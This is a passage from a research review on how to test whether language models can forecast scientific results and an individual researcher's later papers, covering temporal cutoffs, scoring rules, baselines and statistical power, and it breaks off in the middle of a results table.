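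In *Historical Anchors for Scientific Forecasting on Human-Aware Knowledge Graphs*, Wu, Barron and colleagues (2026) found that hindsight can enter such tests through the choice of how many walks the model learns from. The results depend heavily on this number, more walks are not always better, and a researcher can usually identify the best number only after the discoveries are known. They propose a check that uses only earlier information. It compares the materials closest to the word "thermoelectric" with those closest to known thermoelectrics, and stops adding walks once agreement between the two lists nears its maximum. On average, this came within two percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Tuning an emulation on a researcher's later papers would also introduce hindsight, even if the model had no access to them.

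### Predicting results and milestones

Language models can be used to forecast the outcome of a described experiment. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues gave a model two competing ideas, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety training, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They took the ideas and results from conference papers. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs, then tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea appeared after the model's cutoff. The model could search only for papers published before that date.

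The trained system chose correctly 77% of the time. Without the training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and other leading models of the time did no better. These low scores may understate the models' ability, because Wen and colleagues asked every question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that kept changing its answer would therefore score below 50%. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45% to 54%, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to train a small point-in-time model this way.

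Papers usually report that their new method beats older ones, so a system could do well just by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found similar accuracy when the older idea had performed better. Their comparison with human experts is less certain. On 45 pairs about language processing, the system got 29 right, and the majority vote of five experts got 22. Choosing the best expert for each topic in hindsight gave 27. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, which cannot have leaked, the system got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

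Later work suggests that models forecast better when they learn from past experiments. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* found that small models trained on past results could match or beat leading models at comparing the likely success of research ideas. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used over 2,600 records of AI experiments. Giving models lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27, and could help more than switching to another model. An emulation given only a researcher's papers would lack many of these lessons, because failed experiments are seldom published.

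Predicting which of two ideas will win is easier than predicting what science will achieve. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on CUSP, a set of 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. The models answered up to four kinds of question about each advance: whether it would happen by a given date, which of several approaches would achieve it, how the model would achieve it, and when it would appear. The main results cover advances after each model's cutoff.

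GPT-5.4, the best model at choosing an approach, picked the right one of four options 79% of the time. It was right about whether an advance would happen only 49% of the time, less than the 57% it would have scored by always answering "no". In one case it rejected a real finding about opioid drugs as too specific to be likely, then accepted an altered version that the study had not found. Other papers might have supported some of the altered claims, which would make the official answers wrong, but that is unlikely to explain scores this low. All six models also tended to predict dates that were too late, GPT-5.4 by a median of six and a half months.

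The questions most relevant to an emulation asked for a plan without offering options. A language model scored the plans out of 10 on several qualities. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the score for specific detail rose from 2.9 to 6.2, but the score for resemblance to what the scientists did rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. This difference is to be expected if a problem has many reasonable solutions and the choice among them depends on the researcher. The multiple-choice questions do not show this difficulty because they include the real solution among the options.

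Given the same background material on 100 AI advances, people correctly judged whether an advance would happen 73% of the time, against 52.5% for GPT-4o. The participants answered after many of the events had occurred, and some may have half-remembered the answers, although they were told to skip anything they recognised. GPT-4o is also an old model, and all six models in the study are older than today's best. *CUSP* supplies its own questions, whereas *PreScience* and IdeaForecastBench, the test by Li, Tang and colleagues, score freely written forecasts against later papers.

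### Do the forecasts predict what is true?

In Berkeley Lab's announcement of the thermoelectrics study, co-author Anubhav Jain says the algorithm can find "things that people should study but haven't studied so far". The test on later abstracts measured which materials people did study, so a report that a material was a poor thermoelectric would still have counted as a success. The other tests differ in how much a correct forecast depends on the idea being right.

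| Forecast | What counts as correct | Must the idea work? |
|---|---|---|
| New thermoelectrics (Tshitoyan and colleagues) | An abstract mentions the material with a thermoelectric keyword | No |
| New links (Krenn and colleagues) | Two concepts appear in one title or abstract | No |
| COVID-19 drugs (Sourati and Evans) | The drug enters a clinical trial | No |
| Drugs for other diseases (Sourati and Evans) | Expert curators record an association | Usually |
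| Better of two ideas (Wen and colleagues) | The idea wins on more of the benchmarks | Yes, on those benchmarks |
| Scientific advances (CUSP) | Somebody publishes the advance by the date | Yes, but somebody must also try it |

Attention can dominate a forecast even when a discovery has to be real. If every success gets published, then

P(discovery) = P(someone studies it) × P(it works).

Suppose researchers have a 50% chance of studying material X, which has a 20% chance of working, and a 5% chance of studying material Y, which has an 80% chance of working. The probability of a discovery is then 10% for X and 4% for Y. A good forecaster of discoveries should rank X first, while a laboratory looking for a material that works should try Y.

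Some evidence suggests that the forecasts also reflect how well the materials perform. Tshitoyan and colleagues compared their predictions with physics calculations of the power factor, which partly determines how good a thermoelectric is. Their ten highest-ranked unstudied materials with available calculations had an average power factor of 40.8, against 11.5 for all unstudied candidates and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics. The embeddings were not trained directly on these calculations. The ranking also had a rank correlation of 0.59 with laboratory measurements of 83 materials, compared with 0.31 for the calculations. This second comparison is weaker evidence, because the abstracts used for training may have described how well some of those materials performed.

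Sourati and Evans tried to separate what is promising from what is popular. They scored each material for its plausibility, based on the text, and for its distance from the scientists who study the property. A setting called β, from −1 to 1, controls how the two scores combine. Negative values favour materials those scientists are likely to think of, and positive values favour ones they are likely to miss. Only plausibility counts at 0, and only distance counts at −1 or 1.

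As β rose past 0, the share of predictions that researchers later studied fell sharply. The predictions' quality, as estimated by physics calculations or data on protein interactions, held up until β reached about 0.4. In the cases examined, it rose above the average for published discoveries before it fell. The best range was usually 0.2 to 0.3, where the hypotheses were promising but scientists were very unlikely to pursue them. These estimates cannot replace making the materials or testing the drugs. But if they are roughly right, a temporal holdout would count many of the method's best ideas as errors because nobody studied them.

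## How should a prediction be scored against what the researcher went on to write?

An emulation's prediction will almost never match a later paper word for word, so the tester needs a rule for how close it must be. Existing studies use four kinds of score: the probability the model assigns to the real text, its accuracy in choosing between the real text and an altered version, the similarity between an abstract it writes and the real one, and the accuracy of its specific claims, checked one at a time. A model can do well on any of these with little information about the researcher.

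### The probability of the real text

The simplest score is the perplexity of the researcher's later abstracts under the emulation, which the tester can calculate without judging what the abstracts mean. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability, and Cheng and colleagues used it to date a model's knowledge. If the abstracts have lower perplexity under the emulation than under a general model, the emulation has learned something about the researcher.

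A model that assigns high probability to a researcher's later text may have learned only how the researcher writes. *The Topic Confusion Task* (2021) describes a method for identifying authors that trains one language model per candidate, then attributes an anonymous document to the candidate whose model assigns it the highest probability. *Authorship Attribution Using a Neural Network Language Model* (2016) applied a similar method to the text of taught courses. Its neural models were more likely than an older method, based on counting word sequences, to confuse two courses by the same instructor, which suggests they had learned more about the instructor than about the subject.

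Small differences in style can greatly change the probability of a whole abstract. Suppose an abstract has 200 tokens and an emulation raises the average log probability per token by 0.1. Perplexity falls by only about 10%, but the probability of the whole abstract rises by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. The emulation could achieve this by matching a few of the researcher's favourite phrases and a habit of writing short sentences, so the increase alone is not strong evidence of foresight.

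Scoring this way also gives the model much of the answer, because it reads the researcher's statement of the problem before it predicts the method. A tester could reduce both difficulties by having another model rewrite every abstract in the same neutral style and by scoring only the title, but that leaves very little text to score.

### Choosing between real and altered versions

Style matters much less if the model chooses between two versions of the same text. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench from 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Each abstract has an altered version that reports a different result but still makes sense. An alteration can be as small as changing "decreases" to "increases", according to *Matching domain experts by training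 from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024), which uses the same test. The model reads the two versions separately, and the one with the lower perplexity counts as its choice.

The language models averaged 81.4% and 171 human experts averaged 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable about an item's subject reached 66.2%. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the result, so they were using the background and methods too. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts, and the models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones.

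They also measured how far the models and the experts found the same items difficult, which matters more for emulation. The correlation averaged 0.75 between one model and another but only 0.15 between a model and the experts. The models beat the experts but made largely different mistakes, whereas a faithful emulation would make the same mistakes as the experts.

The altered versions test resemblance only if they change something the researcher decides. For example, if a researcher's later paper argues that a safety technique is too unreliable to use, the altered version could argue that it is reliable enough with monitoring. The tester would then compare the emulation with the same base model without the researcher's papers, since a general model might pick the real version because its argument is better. This format works well for testing judgments but less well for topics, because both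 versions reveal the paper's topic.

### Comparing a generated abstract with the real one

The emulation gets fewer hints if it has to write the abstract itself. *PreScience* includes such a task, using AI papers posted between October 2024 and September 2025. A model receives the titles and abstracts of a paper's "influential references", the one to ten earlier works most central to it, and writes its own title and abstract for that paper.

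Counting shared words is a poor way to score a prediction, because two abstracts can describe the same finding in different words or different findings in similar words. *PreScience* uses a score called LACER, in which GPT-5 rates from 1 to 10 how closely the predicted abstract resembles the abstract of the target paper. GPT-5 first sees five example sequences. Each starts at 1 with an earlier paper that the target cites and ends at 10 with a paraphrase of the target's abstract. GPT-5 wrote the steps in between by changing one aspect at a time, such as the type of contribution or the design of the model.

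*PreScience* checked LACER against 250 similarity rankings by experts, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. LACER's agreement with the experts (0.53) was close to their agreement with one another (0.57). BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's representations of their words, reached 0.40, and ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences, reached 0.27. This is a good result for an automatic score, but the experts were *PreScience*'s own authors and the rankings covered only ten target papers.

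| Text compared with the real abstract | Average LACER score |
|---|---|
| Random paper from the same category | 1.27 |
| Abstract by Qwen 3 8B, trained on earlier papers | 3.99 |
| Random influential reference, copied unchanged | 4.31 |
| Abstract by GPT-4o | 4.71 |
| Abstract by Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.04 |
| Abstract by GPT-5 | 5.64 |
| Abstract by GPT-5, also given the authors' earlier papers | 5.72 |
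| Abstract by GPT-5, with tools to search the earlier literature | 5.86 |
| Paraphrase of the real abstract | 10.00 |

GPT-5 scored 5.64 out of 10, but submitting one of the references unchanged scores 4.31. GPT-5 therefore covered only 23% of the distance between the score for copying and the score for a paraphrase. The trained Qwen model scored lower than copying. The judge seems more lenient than its own examples, which place a copied reference at 1.

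The choice of judge affects the size of GPT-5's lead. On a sample of 1,000 papers, GPT-5 beat a copied reference by 1.36 points when GPT-5 was the judge, but by only 0.60 when Claude Opus 4.5 was. The two judges ranked the models in a mostly similar order. Still, a tester should avoid using the same model to write and score the predictions.

The most interesting result for an emulation is that GPT-5's score rose from 5.64 to 5.72 when it also read the authors' earlier papers. *PreScience* reports this as a reliable improvement, but it is tiny. One reason may be that the model saw at most three recent papers per author and 15 in total, much less than a career's work. Another may be that the papers have about five authors on average, so no single person's record determines what a paper says.

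The references also contained much of what could be learned from an author's history. One target paper is about finding a direction in a language model's internal activity that shows when a question can't be answered. Its references include a paper on linear directions that represent truth and several on unanswerable questions. Anyone who knows that a researcher is about to combine those papers can guess most of the idea, and GPT-5 with search tools scored 9 out of 10 for proposing to find a linear direction for answerability.

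Finding the right references is much harder. When *PreScience* gave systems only the authors and the earlier literature, the best systems got 6–7% of their top guesses right, with the number of guesses set to the number of influential references in the paper. A score of 5.72 therefore doesn't mean that a model can predict more than half of a researcher's next abstract from the researcher's record.

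### Giving credit for any later paper

A prediction can be reasonable and still miss one particular abstract. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* therefore gives credit for resembling any later paper in its collection. Its Future Alignment Score for a proposal P is

FAS(P) = max *s*(P, *p*), over the ten later papers *p* closest to P,

where *s* is a language model's rating of the resemblance between P and *p*. A search tool picks the ten papers, and only the highest rating counts.

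The study tested models on 819 cases built from papers at three large machine-learning conferences in 2025. Training Qwen2.5-14B on 2024 papers, with written-out reasoning for each part of a proposal, raised its average score from 63.0 to 69.7 out of 100. The main systems ranked in the same order when the team changed the judge or the number of papers retrieved. In a blind comparison of 60 pairs, experts preferred the trained model's proposal 25 times and one derived from a real paper 25 times, with 10 ties. This is evidence that the proposals are good, but it doesn't show whether a particular person would have written them.

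Here too, much of the score comes from a hint, because each case includes a research question taken from the real target paper. The untrained model scored 62.6 with the question alone, almost as much as with the question and the cited papers together, but only 51.3 with the cited papers alone. An emulation that has to find its own question has a much harder task.

Taking the highest rating is well justified, because an average over the ten papers would favour bland proposals that sit in the middle of a topic. However, the chance of finding at least one match grows with the number of papers compared. If a proposal has an independent 0.5% chance of matching each paper, its chance of matching at least one of *N* papers is 1 − 0.995^*N*. That is 10% for one researcher's 20 later papers but over 99% for a field's next 1,000. A proposal can therefore be almost certain to match some paper in the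 field and still be a very poor prediction of one researcher's work.

The hit rate depends as much on the threshold for a match as on the number of papers. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) compared 200 ideas from a language model with 27,589 later AI papers, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Nearly all the similarities fell between 0.91 and 0.98. With a threshold of 0.93, almost every idea matched at least one paper. At 0.96, 81% of the ideas matched when the model had searched the literature first, compared with 42% when it had not. A tester who picks the threshold after seeing the results could report almost any hit rate.

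Jiang's test is also an example of a faulty cutoff. The model could search only for papers from before June 2023, but its training data ran to December 2023. Those six months let the model train on part of the period it was predicting, though the paper describes them as a safety margin against leakage. One of the model's best matches was to IP-Adapter, an image-generation method that first appeared in August 2023.

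### Why vague predictions do well

Breadth is a more general problem, and Li and colleagues examined it directly. For each of the five ideas that a system offers in IdeaForecastBench, a search tool finds the ten most similar papers from roughly the next four months. A language model then rates each paper from 0 to 3 on three things: whether it addresses the same problem (*P*), whether it uses the same method (*M*), and how fully it carries out the specific idea (*S*). The idea counts as correct if some paper has

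*P* + *M* ≥ 5 and *S* ≥ 2.

Each paper can confirm only one of the five ideas. The main measure is the hit rate at 5.

The hit rate depended heavily on how a system processed the earlier papers. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.571 when given up to 20 recent abstracts, but 0.949 when it first condensed up to 60 recent papers into a paragraph and used only that paragraph to make predictions. The same change raised GPT-4.1's hit rate from 0.487 to 0.756. A small, older model thus appeared to predict the next few months of research almost perfectly, and better than a much larger one.

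Li and colleagues suspected that Qwen's ideas were broader. They had a language model rate each idea in a sample for generality, on a scale from 0 to 12, without showing it the later papers or which system had written the idea. Ideas written from summaries averaged 6.58 for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.58 for GPT-4.1. Across all the systems in the sample, the most general ideas came true about twice as often as the most specific (41% versus 21%).

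Part of Qwen's lead may be real foresight rather than vagueness, and the hit rate can't separate the two. Generality correlated only weakly with success (0.17), and the systems differed in other ways. A stricter rule, requiring *S* = 3, doesn't settle the question either. It reduced Qwen's lead over GPT-4.1 only from 19 to 16 percentage points, but a paper can fully carry out a very broad idea, so *S* doesn't measure how specific the prediction was.

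One way to avoid rewarding generic predictions is to divide the share of the researcher's later papers that match a prediction by the share of other people's papers in the field that match it. Suppose an emulation of an alignment researcher predicts that she will study how to make language models more honest. That prediction matches 60% of her later papers and 50% of everyone else's, so the ratio is 1.2. The emulation also predicts that she will test whether a model's internal activity reveals when it is lying. That prediction matches 10% of her later papers and 0.5% of everyone else's, so the ratio is 20. Hit rate alone would rank the first prediction much higher, although it contains almost no information about her.

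Whether vague ideas score well depends on the scoring method. In Jiang's test, proposals for "holistic frameworks" and "unified approaches" often matched nothing, because no real paper's abstract was similar enough. Such proposals seem more likely to count as matches when the scorer is a language model that readily finds connections than when a match requires high similarity.

### Matching specific claims

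A tester can also limit vagueness by splitting a prediction into claims and checking each one. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for over 90,000 research proposals in *IdeaTaste*. Their AI agents could search papers published up to the end of 2025, and the team compared the proposals with papers from January to August 2026. A language model summarised each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another language model then judged whether two documents agreed under each heading.

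Agreement on some headings means much more than on others, so each has the weight

*w* = −log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of real papers that agree with at least one of their five nearest neighbours under that heading. In machine learning systems, 28% of the 2026 papers shared a problem with a neighbour and 4% shared an approach. A matching problem therefore has a weight of 1.8 and a matching approach has a weight of 4.6. A prediction that names only the problem gets some credit, but not much.

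The separate headings also show where predictions fail. One 2026 paper is about large models that keep some of their components, called experts, in slow memory. Its solution is to train the model to reuse recently loaded experts. One AI proposal for the same problem was to predict which experts the model would need and load them in advance, while another matched the paper's solution. A single similarity score might be high for both. In general, the agents matched the real papers' problems and motivations far more often than their approaches and plans.

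*IdeaTaste* also gives a realistic standard of success. When the team compared the 2026 papers with one another, they scored only 10.5% to 13.9%, because researchers in the same field do different things. The agents reached about 18% of that level on average. A raw score of 12% is about as close as real papers get to one another, but without this comparison it would look poor, and a score of 2% would look like total failure.

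Rarity weights don't solve every scoring problem. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most ideas, but human reviewers gave it the lowest marks, 22.5 out of 100 overall against 49.5 for the real papers. Perhaps its proposals were less specific, but Zhong and colleagues didn't test this. In *IdeaTaste*, reviewers who didn't know where the proposals came from also gave those that matched no later paper a lower expected chance of success than those that did (46.6 against 54.2 out of 100). This is some reason to take misses seriously, although Sourati and Evans's results suggested that a temporal holdout would reject many good ideas because nobody pursued them.

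All of this depends on a judge that can recognise a match, which people also find difficult. In an earlier study for IdeaForecastBench, eight people judged pairs of ideas and papers and agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (Fleiss' κ of 0.135, where 1 is perfect agreement). *Reconstruction* (2026), a benchmark in which models try to recover a paper's idea from its bibliography, lists human validation of its automatic judge as future work.

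A test on one researcher is small enough for people to score without relying on an automatic judge. With 20 later papers, five predictions from the emulation and five from a control, there are only 200 pairs of prediction and paper. Several experts could judge every pair without knowing which system made the prediction. They should write down each paper's main claims before they see any predictions, so that a clever prediction can't influence how they read the paper.

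### What to compare the score with

A score means little without baselines, and a test of one researcher needs at least five. The simplest is to predict that the researcher will repeat their last topic. Simple rules like this can be hard to beat. When Ai2 first released *PreScience*, counting how often two people had already published together predicted future coauthors better than all the machine-learning baselines. A later system, which an AI agent designed over 12 hours, scored 0.49 against the count's 0.40 on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1.

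A second baseline predicts that the researcher will move to whichever neighbouring topic is growing fastest. In *PreScience*, extending each topic's past growth in a straight line explained about 15% of the variation in how the popularity of 202 AI topics changed over the following year. This baseline is weak, but an emulation that can't beat it on one person's papers has probably learned only the field's trends.

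The third baseline is the matched-history control. Pandey and colleagues kept the cutoff, the candidate papers and the correct answers the same for every history, and averaged the results for the three matched histories. For an emulation, the tester would use the same procedure to build three more emulations from other researchers' records, and score their predictions against the original researcher's later papers. A match from a distant field is too easy to beat, while a close coauthor's record may contain many of the same papers.

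Another check is to shuffle any information added to the researcher's record. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026), which ranks later papers by how likely a given author is to have written them, tested whether adding coauthors' papers improves the ranking. It did not improve on using the author's own titles and abstracts alone. When the study shuffled the coauthors, its tuning procedure gave them a weight of zero, as it should.

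The other two baselines come from people. One is a colleague who knows the researcher well and could read the same record and make the same number of predictions. This shows whether the emulation offers anything that a developer couldn't learn by asking a colleague. The colleague may know about plans and conversations that the emulation has never seen, which makes the comparison harder for the emulation but more realistic. The comparison works properly only if the colleague makes the predictions before the papers appear, because people can't reliably set aside what they already know.

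The researcher's own forecast is the most informative of the five comparisons. Suppose a researcher lists five projects at the cutoff, and only 8 of the next 20 papers match any of them. An emulation that also gets 8 has matched the researcher, even though 40% sounds low. The forecast's score gives a rough estimate of how well anyone could predict the work, given the role of chance. An emulation could still score higher, because people overestimate how many of their plans they will carry out, and it might learn to discount them. Researchers might also stick to a plan because they have written it down. For a cutoff in the past, old grant proposals could stand in for a forecast, though applicants write them partly to please a committee.

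### Why one career rarely settles the question

Even with the right baselines, one researcher provides very little data. Suppose a researcher writes 20 papers after the cutoff. An emulation built from the researcher's own history predicts 9 of them, and one from a matched history predicts 6. The difference is only three papers, though the hit rates of 45% and 30% make it look like a clear advantage for the researcher's own history.

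| | Matched history hits | Matched history misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own history hits | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Own history misses | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 6 | 14 | 20 |

The two emulations did equally well on 13 of the papers, since both predicted 4 and both missed 9. Only the other 7 can show which is better, and the researcher's own history won 5 of those and lost 2. If the two histories were equally useful, each of the 7 papers would be like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of 5 or more wins out of 7 is

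(21 + 7 + 1) / 2⁷ = 29/128 ≈ 0.23,

where 21, 7 and 1 are the numbers of ways to win exactly 5, 6 and 7. An advantage this large for the matched history would have been equally surprising, so the exact two-sided sign test doubles the figure and gives *p* ≈ 0.45. Two equally good histories would produce a gap at least this lopsided almost half the time.

With 7 informative papers, even 6 wins and 1 loss would give *p* ≈ 0.13. The researcher's own history would have to win all 7 for *p* to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. If the proportions in the table stayed the same, the result would first become significant at around 80 papers, where 20 wins and 8 losses give *p* ≈ 0.04. An 80% chance of detecting an advantage of this size would require roughly 120 papers, which would take a researcher 30 years to write at four a year.

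A researcher's papers are not independent, so the number of papers overstates the sample size. One project may produce three papers in two years, and an emulation that guesses the project will get all three right. The tester should group papers by project and count each group once, which might reduce 20 papers to 10 or fewer groups.

Finer scores can recover some of the information that a hit-or-miss score loses, such as whether the right answer was the emulation's first guess or its fifth, or whether it just missed the list. Pandey and colleagues used a ranking measure for their main comparison of histories and treated the hit rate as supporting evidence. Scoring each paper's problem, approach and conclusion separately also helps, provided the tester doesn't count three claims from one paper as three independent results.

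The most effective way to get more data is to run the same test on many researchers. The tester can calculate the difference in score between own and matched histories for each person, then check whether the average difference is positive. With 50 researchers and 20 papers each, a gap of 15 percentage points should be easy to detect. But this would show only that the method works for researchers in general. A developer who wants to rely on the emulation of one person would still have only that person's 20 papers as direct evidence, and would have to assume the method works as well for that person as for the others.

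## How well do models predict one person's later work?

A researcher's publication record reveals a fair amount about what they will read next, but existing models learn little from it about how they will approach a problem. The closest tests so far require a model to predict a researcher's references, recognise their later papers, or solve a problem as they would. Solving a problem comes nearest to testing an emulation, but the study that tested this used papers the models may already have read.

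### Predicting references

Systems in *MUSES* rank 2.33 million older works by how likely the next paper a researcher leads is to cite them. The cutoff is the date of the previous paper the researcher led. The system has no access to that paper, so it has to predict the references of the second paper the researcher leads after the available record ends. Pandey and colleagues treat the last author as the leader, which suits most laboratory sciences but not mathematics or economics, where author lists are often alphabetical. Their test set has 140,278 cases with cutoffs from 2021 to 2023.

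Each ranking gets three scores. CiteNext counts every older work that the next paper cites. CiteNew, the main measure, leaves out works that the researcher had cited before. CiteNew-Isolated also leaves out works that any coauthor from the previous five years had cited, since a colleague could have recommended those. The table gives the hit rate at 100 as a percentage.

| Method | CiteNext | CiteNew | CiteNew-Isolated |
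|---|---|---|---|
| Most-cited works, ignoring the researcher | 7.0 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| BM25 (word matching) | 34.0 | 29.7 | 26.8 |
| SPECTER2 (encoder for scientific papers) | 37.4 | 32.3 | 29.0 |
| GritLM (general-purpose encoder) | 40.4 | 35.5 | 32.2 |
| Personalized PageRank (citation links) | 46.3 | 37.2 | 31.1 |

Personalized PageRank starts from the researcher's papers, follows citation links at random, and ranks works by how often it reaches them. Works the researcher has already cited are only one step away, so this method's score falls the most when those works no longer count. The BM25 query was limited to 128 words, taken from recent titles and, where there was room, parts of the abstracts. Removing the limit raised its CiteNew score only to 32.5%. A very crude record of the researcher's work therefore contains most of what these methods can use.

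The hit rate makes the task look easier than it is. A case has about 16 newly cited works to find on average, and finding one is enough. SPECTER2 finds only 9.45% of them in the average case. Since a case without a hit contributes nothing to that average, the share it finds in cases with a hit is

9.45% / 32.28% ≈ 29%.

SPECTER2 finds none of the researcher's new reading about two times in three, and a good part of it the rest of the time. If each of 16 works had an independent 9.45% chance of making the list, at least one would make it in 1 − 0.9055¹⁶ ≈ 80% of cases, not the observed 32%. This unevenness may partly reflect differences in how many works papers cite, but it also suggests that only a minority of next papers are quite predictable. The unpredictable ones can't all be departures from the researcher's earlier work, because only about one in five papers by physicists shares no references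 with the author's earlier papers.

Combining methods helps, but many cases are still missed. When each of the 24 methods makes 1,000 guesses instead of 100, the share of cases that all of them miss falls from 36% to 16% for newly cited works, and from 58% to 31% for works that the next paper explicitly builds on. A better method might find some of the remaining cases.

### Person or narrow topic?

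For the matched-history control, Pandey and colleagues looked for three other researchers with records of similar size from the same year and the same field. None had written a paper with the original researcher, and the team chose the three whose papers were closest in content. They compared the histories with a measure called nDCG, which rewards a method for ranking correct works near the top. A correct work at rank *r* earns

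1 / log₂(*r* + 1),

which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and about 0.15 for hundredth. The score is the total over the top 1,000 works, divided by the highest total possible.

On newly cited works, researchers' own histories scored 6.3 to 6.9 times as high as the matched histories, depending on the method. Both scores are low on the scale from 0 to 1, at about 0.09 to 0.11 for researchers' own histories and below 0.02 for matched histories.

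Much of the sixfold advantage of researchers' own histories could come from knowing their narrow subject rather than their habits or judgment. Own histories had a hit rate 25 to 30 percentage points higher than matched histories, whose hit rate of about 5% was no better than listing the most cited works in all of science. The history of a stranger who worked on the same questions should do much better, so the matched researchers were probably not very similar. A field contains thousands of specialities, and the closest available match for someone who studies one protein may study a different one. Testing an emulation of an alignment researcher would require closer matches, such as people who have argued about the same few questions for years.

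Leakage is unlikely to explain the advantage, since BM25 shows it too, but leakage could still inflate the encoders' scores. On an earlier version of the benchmark, an encoder released in 2020, before any of the test citations existed, found a newly cited work in 30% of cases, while its successor, SPECTER2, did so in 42%. The newer encoder may be better, or it may have learned something from later papers.

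### The works that shaped the paper

Researchers cite many works out of courtesy or to give background, so Pandey and colleagues also asked corresponding authors which works had inspired their papers. They sent 12,681 invitations and received replies about 2,295 papers, of which 1,633 gave usable cases. SPECTER2 ranked at least one of the named works in its top 100 in 52% of cases. The figure was 30% when the team counted only works the author had never cited before.

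The results were weakest in computer science and mathematics, the group closest to AI research. The hit rate there was 32% for all named works and 16% for those the author had never cited. The 16% figure is based on only 44 cases, so the true value could be anywhere from 7% to 27%. The authors who replied may also be unrepresentative, and each invitation listed up to eight of the paper's references, which may have influenced their answers.

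The survey also shows that a reader usually can't tell from a finished paper which works shaped it, and an emulation that learns from papers has the same problem. Among papers with complete reference lists, 10.6% of the works that authors named were missing from the list. The team then used a language model to look for passages in which a paper describes building on another work's ideas or methods, and it found one for only 7.6% of the named works with available text. Two people checked 40 of the works that the model had passed over and found no missed passages.

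SPECTER2 predicts newly cited works better for researchers with longer records, but it predicts the works they build on hardly any better. In a subset of 6,659 cases, its hit rate for newly cited works was 39% for researchers with three earlier papers and 50% for those with ten or more. For works that the next paper explicitly builds on, the hit rates were 14% and 16%. Researchers with long records may differ in other ways, and the labels for works built on are noisy. In a check against human labels, only about 63% of the passages that the model had given this label were correct. If the pattern is real, adding more of a person's papers to an emulation may improve its choice of references without improving its ideas.

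Knowing the project improves predictions far more. When the team added the next paper's title to the researcher's history, SPECTER2's hit rate for newly cited works rose from 32% to 54%, and adding the abstract raised it to 65%. BM25's hit rate rose from 30% to 40% with the title and to 77% with the abstract. Adding the title of another researcher's next paper, from the same field and year, slightly lowered the scores of the two encoders, so the improvement comes from information about the project itself. A title of about a dozen words can add about 20 percentage points, which suggests that the choice of project is a large part of what is missing from the researcher's history.

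### Recognising a researcher's later papers

*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognise a professor's later work, which a model might do even if it could not predict that work. The models can search files on each professor's papers from 2021 to 2024, without internet access, and answer questions about papers from 2025. In 76 questions, a model has to match a professor with a 2025 paper that has had its authors' names removed, with "None" as one of the options. In another 73, it has to identify the professor's field, and in nine it has to classify a set of recent papers.

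With up to 50 steps to search the files, the models answered about two-thirds of these questions correctly on average. Without the files, their accuracy was near zero. Random guessing among five options would give 20%, so the models without files were probably declining to answer or giving answers in an unusable form. The comparison shows that the models need the files, but not how well a professor's record predicts later work.

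A keyword search would be a more useful comparison because most scientists stay close to their earlier subjects. Someone who wrote about machine translation in 2024 probably used many of the same words in 2025. Ye and colleagues report that matching professors with papers was among the easier tasks in their benchmark, which also covers citations and awards. They did not repeat the test with another professor's papers as the record, so nobody knows how often the answer would have been the same.

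Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the eleven models, could have read some of the papers it had to identify. Its training data runs to July 2025, but the files end in January 2025 for every model except GPT-5.2, for which they end in September.

*The Alien Space of Science* tests a model that matches researchers with combinations of atoms (its units of content). The team trained the model on research published before 2025 and tested it on people who first appeared in the collection in 2025. They removed every atom in the target from the researcher's visible work, so the model could not succeed by finding an idea that appeared in both.

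The test had two versions. In the first, the target was a combination of three atoms that the researcher had used in different papers but never together. The model ranked the right combination above a randomly chosen wrong one 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second, the target was a real paper by the researcher, and the figure fell to 55.1%. At that rate, about 449 of 1,000 papers by other people would rank above the real one.

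Because the shared atoms are hidden, the test covers only departures from a researcher's other work, at least as far as the atoms can detect them. The score of 55.1% is therefore evidence that this other work helps only slightly to predict where a researcher will go when they leave it. Even this may overstate how well a model could predict the future. The researchers were new to the collection in 2025, so their visible work dates from the same year as the paper the model had to match. The model's strict cutoff did not apply to the information it was given about each researcher.

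The same study found a similar contrast for the field as a whole. The team used models trained on earlier papers to score more than a million possible combinations of three atoms, then selected the 10,000 that looked most like real research. This list contained 31% of the combinations that appeared in 2025 papers, 36 times as many as chance would give. Most of the matches were combinations that researchers had already used. For combinations that no earlier paper had used, the list did only 2.35 times better than chance.

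### Solving a problem as the researcher would

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, come closest to testing an emulation's reasoning. They collected first-author papers by 217 prominent AI researchers, grouped each person's papers by topic, and set aside the most recent topic for testing. The main experiments use 100 of the researchers, whose introductions ten doctoral students had divided by hand into background, motivation, approach and solution.

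Gu and colleagues give a model the background of a test paper and have it write the approach and solution. They vary what else the model is given. GPT-5-nano then scores the result from 1 to 5 on how closely it resembles what the researcher proposed.

| Condition | What the model reads besides the background | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
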